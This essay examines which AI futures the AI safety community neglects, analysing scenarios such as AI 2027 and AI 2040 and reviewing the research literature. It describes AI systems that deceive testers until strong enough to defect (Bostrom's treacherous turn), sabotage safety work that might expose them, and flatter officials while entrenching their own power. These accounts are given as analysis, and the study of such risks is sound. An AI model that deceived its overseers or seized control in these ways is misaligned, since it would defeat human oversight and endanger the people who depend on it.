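# Which AI futures the safety community neglects, and whether it should

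## The AI safety community and the futures it writes about

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, institutes, funders and forum writers who work mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Alongside technical research, its members publish scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the future could go. These often end in a fast takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people using them, seize decisive power within months or a few years. Critics inside and outside the community argue that these scenarios share a worldview and that other bad futures get too little analysis, such as those in which people gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, or ordinary institutions entrench harmful arrangements. They also see too little analysis of how countries other than the United States and China could shape the outcome.

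### Who belongs to the community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from the study of existential risk, from effective altruism (a movement that looks for where money and effort do the most good) and from longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). The paper examines web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as the places where the community forms. Members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community can't be defined by a list of employers.

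According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI safety field grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR now work alongside AI companies' own safety teams. Much of the field's money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. Transformer counted more than $205 million since January 2024 from one of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers publish on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, sometimes before the work reaches a conference.

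The scope of AI safety is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), use "Catastrophic Conception" for the habit of defining AI safety by catastrophic harms from future systems. A broader definition includes accidents, misuse and any other harm from AI. Whether the field neglects a given future depends on which definition is used. Under the narrow one, a slow loss of political influence that never becomes a catastrophe is outside the field's scope, so leaving it to others is a division of labour rather than neglect.

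Outsiders most easily confuse AI safety with AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on harms that deployed systems already do, such as biased lending or hiring. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers often trace failure to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. In the co-authorship network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. The sample leaves out preprints and forum posts, although some of the safety community's main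 scenarios first appeared on forums.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a stronger critique from the ethics side, follows Gebru and Torres in tracing the community's ideas to the eugenics tradition. It also objects that AI companies write their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. The origins of the community's ideas do not determine whether they are true. The objection about frameworks bears more directly on neglect, because a company prepares for the harms its framework lists.

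Scholars in science and technology studies, an older academic field, investigate how people, institutions and machines shape one another. Many of them reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. They would ask who buys an AI system, who regulates it and who resists it before asking what goals the system has. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) found that AI safety researchers pursued such questions at length only where humanity's survival was at stake, though that judgement is now five years old. Scholars in critical futures studies examine images of the future with similar suspicion, asking what assumptions an image rests on, whom it serves and what it leaves out.

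### The basic terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would qualify even if all its subjects survived. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), reserves the word "catastrophic" for disasters that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and gives the Black Death as an example.

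*Alignment* means making AI systems act according to human values or intentions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a failure of alignment in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy does useful work until it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every task. A system that designed better drugs than any pharmacologist but negotiated worse than an ordinary lawyer would not qualify.

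In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain that *takeoff speed* concerns the time between human-level AI and substantially superhuman systems. If AI matched a laboratory's scientists in spring and far surpassed them by winter, the takeoff would be fast. It would be slow if the same change took thirty years. The speed matters because legislatures, courts and voters need time to react.

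*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that has become very difficult or impossible to reverse. It can happen without superintelligence. For example, a welfare agency might dismiss its caseworkers and then be unable to decide a claim without one supplier's model. This is *ordinary lock-in*, which results from contracts, laws, infrastructure and habit. Grey and Segerie discuss a more serious form, *value lock-in*, in which AI entrenches present moral and political views before people have had time to improve them.

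### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A scenario helps people think through what would follow if the world developed in a certain way, and its writers need not believe that it will. One example is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), whose method comes from a 2023 exercise with more than 70 experts. The team chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, such as AI capability and geopolitics, and set two extreme outcomes for each. Of the 32 possible combinations, the team judged 13 coherent, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office added labour displacement as a sixth factor and rewrote the evidence. The five futures run from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and disruption is mild, to "Take-Off", in which misaligned systems pose severe risks. None is given a likelihood,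 and none includes any UK policy response, so that officials can test policies against each. Events cannot refute a set of scenarios as they can a prediction, but the set can still fail by leaving out a future, because officials then won't test policies against it.

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, so others can score it later. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues report, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the same question had yielded 2060. In early 2026, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2033, under a less demanding definition. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They advise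 planners to treat forecasts much as defence planners treat contingencies, which makes forecasts more like scenarios.

A recommendation sets out what people ought to do, as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) does in narrative form. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", whereas it aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, its scenario from the year before. Improbability counts heavily against a forecast, but an unlikely plan may still be the best one available. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that audiences took *AI 2027* as a recommendation whatever its writers intended, and as a warning about competition with China. Gyges cites an interview in which US Vice-President JD Vance indicated that he had read it. The interview is better evidence of the scenario's reach than of how readers understood it.

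### How the standard story formed

People worried about machines escaping human control before the AI safety community existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a catastrophic "dominance of the machine". Later writers took up the argument in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

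Good was more hopeful than many of his successors. The abstract of his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He acknowledged the danger by writing that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes this proviso in *Technological Singularity*. Yudkowsky later started from Good's paragraph to analyze how fast a mind could grow by using its intelligence to improve itself.

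By 2014 the proviso had become the main problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the case for doom from three theses. The first is that the earliest superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a "singleton", a single power able to shape the future alone. The second is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The third is that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to protect itself and acquire resources. A system that fit all three would have the power to overrule people, no built-in reason to care about them, and a use for their resources.

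Bostrom also told this argument as a story. Driverless cars and military robots have accidents at first, then fewer as they get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers test a far more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves well, and then release it. The system has cooperated only because it was weak, and once it is strong enough, it strikes. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". It undermines testing, because researchers would see the same good results from a safe system and from a dangerous one that is waiting until it is stronger. Bostrom did not exclude a slow takeoff, but the story that readers could retell was sudden and centred on one AI.

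Five years later Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that failure would probably not match that image. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure and a sudden one. The slow one comes from pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can find ways to get Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but it can't in the same way help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. Machine learning widens this gap between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that aren't. Companies then pursue measured profit by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and correct the measures. Eventually the system grows too complex for people to reason about, and the corrections are themselves automated and designed to meet measurable goals. People get richer for some time, and there may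 never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The sudden failure Christiano describes starts in the same world. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gains influence. Many such systems could spread through the economy while looking harmless. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes some of them fail, those failures cause others, and people cannot regain control.

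The 2019 post therefore shows that the community had more than one story, but it is weaker evidence that the community took slow futures seriously in their own right. In the comments on LessWrong, Christiano conceded that to an onlooker the slow phase "could be pretty brief", perhaps a year or so before a robot takeover. Carl Shulman thought the middle ground was unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to repair it would soon lose nearly everything. Another commenter, Wei Dai, listed futures that the post left out or made hard to see, including AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane and the premature lock-in of bad values. Dai also worried that one vivid story can stick in readers' minds as the only thing they need to fear.

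### Three senses of neglect

Calling a future neglected can mean that it is *absent* from the published scenarios. This claim is the easiest to check and refute, since a single counterexample is enough. It can also mean that the future gets *thin treatment*, where writers mention it but never work out the actors, the sequence of events and the points at which someone could have acted differently. Testing this claim requires comparing how much detail different futures receive.

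Neglect can also mean *too little work*, given the future's probability, stakes and tractability. As a rough model, the value of one more year of research is *p × s × t*, where *p* is the probability of the bad future, *s* is the loss if it happens, and *t*, its tractability, is the fraction of the risk that the year of research would remove. Suppose two futures are equally bad. One has a probability of 30%, but so many people study it that another year of research removes one part in 10,000 of the risk. The other has a probability of 5%, and another year removes one part in 1,000. The products are 0.00003*s* and 0.00005*s*, so the extra year is better spent on the less likely future. The numbers are invented, and real estimates of *t* are guesses, which makes disputes about this kind of neglect hard to settle.

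A future can be neglected in one sense but not in another. Grey and Segerie's chapter has a section on "enfeeblement", people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they once did themselves. But the appendix works out only two scenarios, *The Production Web* and *AI 2027*, so enfeeblement has no scenario of its own. A table of contents doesn't show whether it also gets too little work.

The critics' complaint centres on three classes of future:

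- slow erosion, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state with no single seizure of power (Kulveit and co-authors named their 2025 account of it "gradual disempowerment");
- ordinary lock-in, in which contracts, laws, infrastructure and habit make a harmful use of AI very hard to undo;
- futures in which governments, companies and publics outside the United States and China do much of the shaping.

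For each of them it is an open question whether the community neglects it, and in which of the three senses.

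## Assumptions and metaphors in AI 2027 and AI 2040

Judging whether a future is neglected requires knowing what the published scenarios contain and what their writers assume. Critical futures studies has methods for identifying both. AI 2027 and AI 2040, both by the AI Futures Project, make good test cases because they are well known outside the safety community. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), which introduces an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, puts AI 2027's readership in the millions.

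### How causal layered analysis works

Sohail Inayatullah, a futures researcher, described *causal layered analysis* in the journal *Futures* in 1998 and gave a later version in *The Causal Layered Analysis (CLA) Reader* (2004). In this method, an analyst reads an account of the future at four levels and asks different questions at each. Inayatullah illustrates the levels with the complaint that "Johnny can't read".

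- At the level of the *litany*, the official and mostly unquestioned account, the analyst asks which facts people repeat. Here that is the complaint itself.
- At the level of *social causes*, or systems, the analyst asks what produces those facts, for example by tracing how information passes between parent, teacher, principal and child.
- At the level of *worldview*, the analyst asks which beliefs make the system seem natural and who would see it differently. Some people value schooling because it helps a country compete, while others would rather do away with schools.
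- At the level of *myth or metaphor*, the analyst asks what image gives the worldview its emotional force. A teacher may picture the pupil as an empty vessel to fill or as a seed to water.

Even the choice of what to forecast can carry an assumption. Inayatullah asks, for example, why demographers forecast population instead of studying communities, and why they focus more on growth rates than on levels of consumption. If they had chosen a different unit, they would have produced a different set of futures.

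The futures scholar Peter Bishop objected that the method ranks deep values above surface facts. Inayatullah concedes that it gives depth a higher value, but replies that an analyst has to keep moving between the levels, and that staying at the level of myth while ignoring data is "just as likely a recipe for disaster".

Inayatullah doesn't offer the method as a way to make predictions. An analyst can use it to show that a forecast depends on some belief, for example that a more intelligent system will always outmanoeuvre a less intelligent one. That belief may be correct even if it is hidden and convenient for the people who hold it, and checking it takes evidence from outside the text.

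In *Beyond Capitalist Realism*, Goode and Godhe (2017) propose Critical Future Studies, a programme for studying images of the future anywhere in public culture, from think-tank reports to science fiction films. They supply questions to ask about each image, including who would and would not want to live in that future, what sort of people live there, whether it comes about by fate or through somebody's actions, and who produced the image, with what interests and resources.

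Goode and Godhe also disagree with Inayatullah about how easily the present can be changed. He treats it as the fragile victory of one way of talking over others, which suggests that better criticism could dislodge it. They argue that economics, institutions, violence and the biosphere shape the future along with ideas, so the present may be harder to change. For example, a country with the chips and electricity to train a frontier model would still have them if people adopted a new metaphor for AI.

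They say openly that they want more democratic control over the future and distrust the idea that it is best left to experts. A scholar who brings those values to a scenario by professional forecasters will probably find it technocratic, so that finding needs support from specific passages.

### What happens in the two scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up AI research, and each generation helps build the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 (the numbers that make up the trained model), and China's leading AI company, DeepCent, starts using them. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. By September it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed and making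 a year of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 has goals that its makers did not intend, because training rewarded success at tasks and could rarely distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work that might expose it. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee.

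The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and helps arrange a peace treaty with China that is in fact a bargain between the two countries' misaligned AIs. In mid-2030, the AI that results from the treaty kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but remains under the committee's control. The two countries make a deal, and from 2029 poverty disappears and many diseases become curable.

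The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, following whatever seemed most plausible. It then looked for the most likely route from the same branching point to a world where humans stay in control. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors, and on comments from more than 100 readers. In a note added in November 2025, it explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

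*AI 2040: Plan A* followed on 9 July 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence in this story would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040 through a verifiable deal against runaway intelligence explosions. People use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, and they try to keep every step reversible. This is a slowdown only compared with the alternative, since the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports. A Citizen's Dividend distributes the gains to the population.

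The deal relies on what the team calls total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) quotes the core promise: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." A company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to hurry towards it. The plan also steers progress towards larger training runs, which inspectors can monitor more easily than new ideas. It aims to deter cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat against each side's computing hardware. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* (2026) summarises the argument as a call for "a compute treaty, not a set of voluntary lab promises". Co-author Thomas Larsen, speaking to Axios for its *First look* (2026), wanted the change to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. The document also considers alternatives, from an open race (Plan D)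 to a freeze on AI capabilities (Plan S).

### The figures and the causes behind them

The litany of *AI 2027* consists largely of numbers, including figures for computing power, OpenBrain's share of the world's chips and how many months DeepCent is behind. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast with AI as they would without it, and in September 2027 about 50 times as fast. The scenario also quantifies public opinion, putting OpenBrain's net approval at minus 35%.

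These figures have the merit of letting other people score the forecast. They also focus readers' attention on who is ahead at each point and by how much. The scenario keeps no running total of how many decisions officials could still make without AI, or how many hospitals could change supplier within a year. Tracking those quantities over the same months would make different failures visible. *CLA Basics*, a page on Inayatullah's Metafuture website, describes the litany as an account that leaves people feeling they have no agency. That description fits readers of *AI 2027*'s charts, who can watch the curves rise but have no part in the events they plot.

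Two systemic causes drive the story in AI 2027: AI speeds up AI research, and rivalry keeps anyone from stopping. In September 2027 the safety team wants to set Agent-4 aside, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is close behind. The same argument comes up again in October, before the vote. In the race ending, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Even in the slowdown ending, some people beg for more time before the step to superintelligence, but it goes ahead because of DeepCent's progress.

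In AI 2027, ordinary institutions mostly just slow things down. Pentagon procurement delays adoption in 2026, and drug approval is still "excruciatingly slow" in 2028 in the race ending, but neither delay affects the outcome. Nobody in the story signs a ten-year contract that a later government can't get out of. Lock-in by habit gets a sentence or two, as when officials come to feel that losing Agent-5 would be as disabling as working without a laptop.

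*AI 2040* also assumes that AI research would speed itself up if nobody restrained it, and that rivalry prevents restraint. The treaty is meant to remove that rivalry. A reader who doubts that rivalry is the main obstacle to restraint will doubt both scenarios.

### Who acts, and what counts as a good ending

A small number of people make the important decisions in *AI 2027*: OpenBrain's leaders, the American President, China's General Secretary and their advisers. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee grows to between ten and twenty people, about half of them technology executives. Many other groups appear but decide nothing. Ten thousand people protest in Washington, and Congress issues subpoenas. America's allies, who have been "out of the loop", hold summits to demand a pause, while Africa, South America and the Middle East only watch.

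The public still has some influence in AI 2027. A leak to a newspaper leads to the creation of the Oversight Committee, and AI 2027 cites "immense public pressure" as one reason for the vote to slow down. Citizens can frighten the people in charge into a better choice, but they never get to make the choice themselves.

*AI 2040* depends even more on one government. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and obstructs America when doing so benefits them. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed a related assumption, that by 2028 political leaders have come to see AI and competition with China as a single problem, as the safety community does. The reader thought most politicians see them as two unconnected issues. The reader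 also asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies, since it has the legal means and the companies are unpopular. Something close to this happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which the group wrote a year earlier. There, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing companies' projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

In that ending, a good outcome is one in which humans remain in control, and AI 2027 also discusses which humans that would be. A long note describes how an executive or a president could use obedient AI to seize power. When voters ask in 2028 who controls the AIs, the Vice President refers vaguely to a group of experts. The opposing candidate wants Congress in charge. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election.

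Goode and Godhe ask who would want to live in a given future, and the answer differs between countries. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China's AI secretly betrays its own country, and the American AI secures most of the resources in space. Chinese readers could reasonably see this hopeful ending as a defeat. *AI 2027* states that its authors do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, so *AI 2040* is better evidence of what they want. It presents the good life as safety, fast-growing wealth and a fair share of that wealth. One comment on the scenario discusses an epilogue in which everyone receives a tradable claim on outer space. People in this scenario are rich and mostly don't work, so someone worried about the slow erosion of human influence would ask why a government should keep listening to them.

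The race ending of AI 2027 also includes a brief version of slow erosion. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it chooses to work through existing politics and entrench itself gradually. By late 2029 most people either live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their jobs, with "leaders still leading, managers still managing". Agent-5 has captured political institutions too thoroughly for resistance. This phase lasts about two years and leads to mass killing. The best-known scenario of fast takeover therefore includes a loss of human influence without a coup, but only as the last stage before the catastrophe, and it doesn't show what would happen if that stage continued.

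### Race, adviser and handover

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders want to win "twin arms races", one against China and one against their American competitors. In an ordinary race, everyone runs on the same track towards a finishing line, and whoever slows down loses. None of this has to be true of AI development. Two countries could want different things from AI, and the first to build a superintelligence might gain nothing from it. The race ending illustrates the second point, since America stays ahead of China's DeepCent but almost every American dies. AI 2027 uses the metaphor as a warning, but nearly all its characters see AI development as a race. Even in the slowdown ending, the President first picks a strategy called "We win, they lose".

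In AI 2027, Agent-5 resembles the flattering courtier of older stories who gains the king's trust and then takes the kingdom. It gives excellent advice and brokers favours between senators. Suspicious people come to trust it more after long talks because it is "so darn lovable and wise". The resemblance to a courtier makes Bostrom's treacherous turn easy to picture.

The slowdown ending also has a courtier, Safer-3. OpenBrain's chief executive checks most decisions with it, and the President consults it about geopolitics. Its advice happens to be honest. In both endings, a few rulers depend on an adviser far cleverer than they are, and the endings differ in whether that adviser is loyal. If dependence itself were the danger, the slowdown ending would be much less happy.

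The central metaphor in *AI 2040* is a handover. Its headings for the final years are "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" (2038), "Beginning to Trust AIs" (2039) and "Passing the Torch to AIs" (2040). A runner who passes the torch does not expect it back, so the metaphor fits poorly with a plan that aims to keep things reversible. If *AI 2040* had described a probation period or a lease instead, it would have had to explain who could end it, and how. In a reply to comments, an author from the AI Futures Project agreed that it may be very hard to make AIs philosophically competent enough for the role, and wished that the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The author hopes that under Plan A many people will have years of access to roughly human-level AIs and will use that time to make progress on the problem.

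### A critic on the payroll

A paid consultant to the AI Futures Project spent part of the year before the launch criticising drafts of *AI 2040*. The team adopted some of the suggestions, then asked the consultant to publish the remaining objections alongside the scenario. It paid for the essay but did not review it. The consultant told readers not to treat the essay as fully unbiased.

The consultant objects to the race metaphor, drawing on the researcher Katja Grace's point that it assumes being ahead is winning. *AI 2040* states that "the US and China don't trust each other" and goes to great lengths to make the treaty verifiable. The consultant thinks this makes racing look like the default and trust look naive. *AI 2040* mentions only in an aside, under the label "Domestic-first Plan A", that the two countries might act sensibly without such a treaty.

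The consultant expects AI to disrupt politics inside the United States and China well before superintelligence. After a decade of social media moderation, American Republicans fear censorship by AI, while Democrats worry about the power of technology entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. In China, the main tension is between the Communist Party and the population, and the country's leaders prize stability. Leaders in both countries may therefore fear AI's effect on their power at home more than they fear each other, and slow AI development for that reason. The consultant concludes that a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation, and adds that leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to consolidate power.

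The historical support for this is weak. The consultant argues that domestic conflicts mattered more than the Soviet Union even at the height of the Cold War, citing civil rights and the Vietnam War. A commenter asked whether Vietnam was a domestic issue, and it was at least as much a part of the contest with communism. The two superpowers also built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while dealing with trouble at home, so domestic politics can take up most of a government's attention without stopping an arms race.

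Talk of a race might cause racing even if the history is wrong. The consultant's main example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who is said to have favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because his logic ruled out muddling through. A better test would be to give officials the same facts with and without describing a race, and see whether their choices changed.

The consultant's other main complaint is that Plan A mixes forecast with recommendation. It is an "optimistic forecast", in which the authors choose among futures that are both fairly good and fairly likely. When humanity hands control to AIs in 2040, a reader can't tell whether the authors consider this the best outcome they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to win support for. The same doubt applies to the phrase "five centuries in five years". The consultant doubts that anyone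 wants scientific progress at that speed, yet it appears in the authors' own recommendation. Readers may conclude that even safety advocates want it, and slower paths will then look politically hopeless. The consultant would have preferred a much slower handover, with time for ordinary people to understand and consent to it, and advised the team to delete every date after the deal, but the team put 2040 in the title.

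One author replied sympathetically to the criticisms and objected only to the charge that the team had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. Other statements from the team partly answer the objection about genre. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that it is meant as a floor, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal leads anywhere as good. An author also told a reader that dismantling the world's supply of advanced chips might be as good as Plan A or better. These remarks show that the team does not regard Plan A as ideal, but not which parts of the story it would change if politics allowed. Listing those parts would have been an easy way to meet the objection.

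### The charge of determinism

A scenario can also express a vision that a whole community holds. The science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls such visions *sociotechnical imaginaries* and defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". This definition would cover a national plan for nuclear power that ministries fund and politicians celebrate in speeches, but not a daydream shared by a few friends.

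*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the concept to compare three groups in the debate over AI risk, with one manifesto-like text representing each. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who worry about extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents those who want AI to advance faster. The *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of present harms. The paper examines each text on four dimensions: its vision of the future, its view of society and its values, the role of science and technology, and whether people can still change course.

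| Text | The future it describes | Who should act | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Misaligned superintelligence disempowers and kills humanity | Governments, with a global "off switch" | Near-certain catastrophe |
| Andreessen | Technology and markets bring growing abundance | Entrepreneurs, free of regulation | Stagnation |
| DAIR | Technology serves marginalised communities, which may also refuse it | Communities and grassroots movements | Deeper inequality |

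The texts differ sharply on the first three dimensions. On the fourth, Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all of them, including DAIR's, which explicitly rejects it. Each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same thinking in policy. For example, they read the regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in the 2023 US executive order as a sign that officials equate scale with danger. The officials may instead have chosen computing power because it is one of the few things about a model that a regulator can measure before its release.

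"Determinism" is a strong word for this finding. A doctor who tells a patient "you will die without surgery" is urging the patient to act, not expressing fatalism, and MIRI's and DAIR's texts give the same kind of warning. If every conditional warning counts as deterministic, then so does every text that urges people to act, and the label can't distinguish between them. The comparison supports the narrower claim that each text offers a single way out and treats the present as the one decisive moment. *AI 2027* is similar, since the fate of the species depends on two votes in a committee of ten. *AI 2040* is less so because it works through several plans.

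Three texts are also a small basis for conclusions about three movements. Manifestos are written to make a choice look stark, so they will make the future seem more inevitable than technical reports or testimony would. MIRI doesn't speak for everyone who worries about extinction. Christiano's 2019 post, from the same community, describes a slow failure that people partly correct along the way. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and leave a fuller classification to later research. They suggest interviews to find out how such ideas reach policymakers. Without that evidence, a text can show what its writers hope for or fear, but not that institutions have adopted the vision, as Jasanoff's definition requires.

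### When two readers find different myths

Interpretations at the deepest level depend heavily on the reader. One analyst sees a treacherous courtier in Agent-5, and so a problem of disloyalty. Another sees the sorcerer's apprentice, whose magic broom won't stop fetching water, and so a problem of carelessness. A third sees the Cold War with new weapons, and so a problem of rivalry between states. All three can quote the scenario in support, but each reading points to a different remedy and a different gap in the literature.

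Analysts can reduce the problem with coding rules, which they write before reading to define what counts as an instance of each category. Oldenburg and Papyshev publish their questions, including whether a text depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency. A coding rule could be more specific. It might count a passage as deterministic only if no actor in the text could change the outcome, and put warnings of the form "unless we act" in a separate category. Under that rule, much of their evidence about MIRI would move to the second category, and their main finding would look quite different.

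A second reader then applies the same rules to the same passages without seeing the first reader's results. Simple percentage agreement overstates their success, because two people who tick boxes at random will sometimes match. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of passages on which the readers agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two readers check 100 passages for the race metaphor. Both find it in 20, neither finds it in 60, and each finds it in 10 where the other does not, so they agree on 80%. Since each reader marks 30% of the passages, they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is moderate agreement. The readers would discuss the 20 disputed passages, tighten the rule and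 test it on new ones.

High agreement still doesn't make a reading correct, because two people with the same training can miss the same things. A safety researcher and a scholar of AI ethics would make a better pair than two members of either group. An analyst who reads a scenario and then reports who is missing will tend to notice the groups they already care about. It is safer to list the groups before reading, including parliaments, courts, trade unions, insurers and the regions of the world, and then record whether each one appears and whether its actions change the outcome. Readers are far more likely to agree on whether a court stops anyone in *AI 2027* than on which myth the story retells.

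## How much attention each kind of future gets

Establishing what a whole community neglects takes counts rather than a close reading of two scenarios. Researchers have counted papers, people, survey answers and entries in lists of risks. These counts measure different things, and few of them separate the three classes of future that critics say the community neglects.

### What peer-reviewed papers discuss

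The most direct support for the critics comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic papers about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates and checking the rest for relevance, they read 110 papers in full and kept the 81 that met their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

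Bareis and colleagues asked which background conditions the papers discuss, whether material (such as chips and server farms), institutional or economic, and found that almost none discuss any. In most, AI is an independent agent whose capabilities simply keep rising. Bareis and colleagues list conditions that no paper used as a starting point, including the international contest over chips, financial bubbles, the concentration of AI infrastructure, the rise of Africa and China's own vision of AI. Ordinary lock-in happens through infrastructure and institutions, and futures outside the United States and China depend on who has access to them. If the finding is right, the academic literature on existential risk contains little about either.

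The review names a few exceptions. Singler examines how stories of an AI apocalypse change how people see themselves. Thorstad argues that AI progress will run into hardware limits and falling research productivity. Leggett compares runaway AI to the corporate market, which he thinks already manipulates people better than any person could.

Bareis and colleagues don't say how many papers were exceptions to this result. They also kept only papers mainly about existential risk, so a study of a city that could no longer change its AI supplier would not have qualified. The review therefore shows how writers on existential risk treat institutions, but not how much research on AI and institutions exists.

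The larger problem is that the review covers only peer-reviewed work in English, and the safety community often publishes elsewhere. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they chose indexed journals because they wanted to examine arguments that had passed some scrutiny. That is sensible for judging the quality of a literature, but it doesn't reliably show which futures a community has considered. Christiano's 2019 account of slow failure was a forum post, so the search could not have found it. *AI 2027* and Kulveit and co-authors' paper on gradual disempowerment appeared after the search date.

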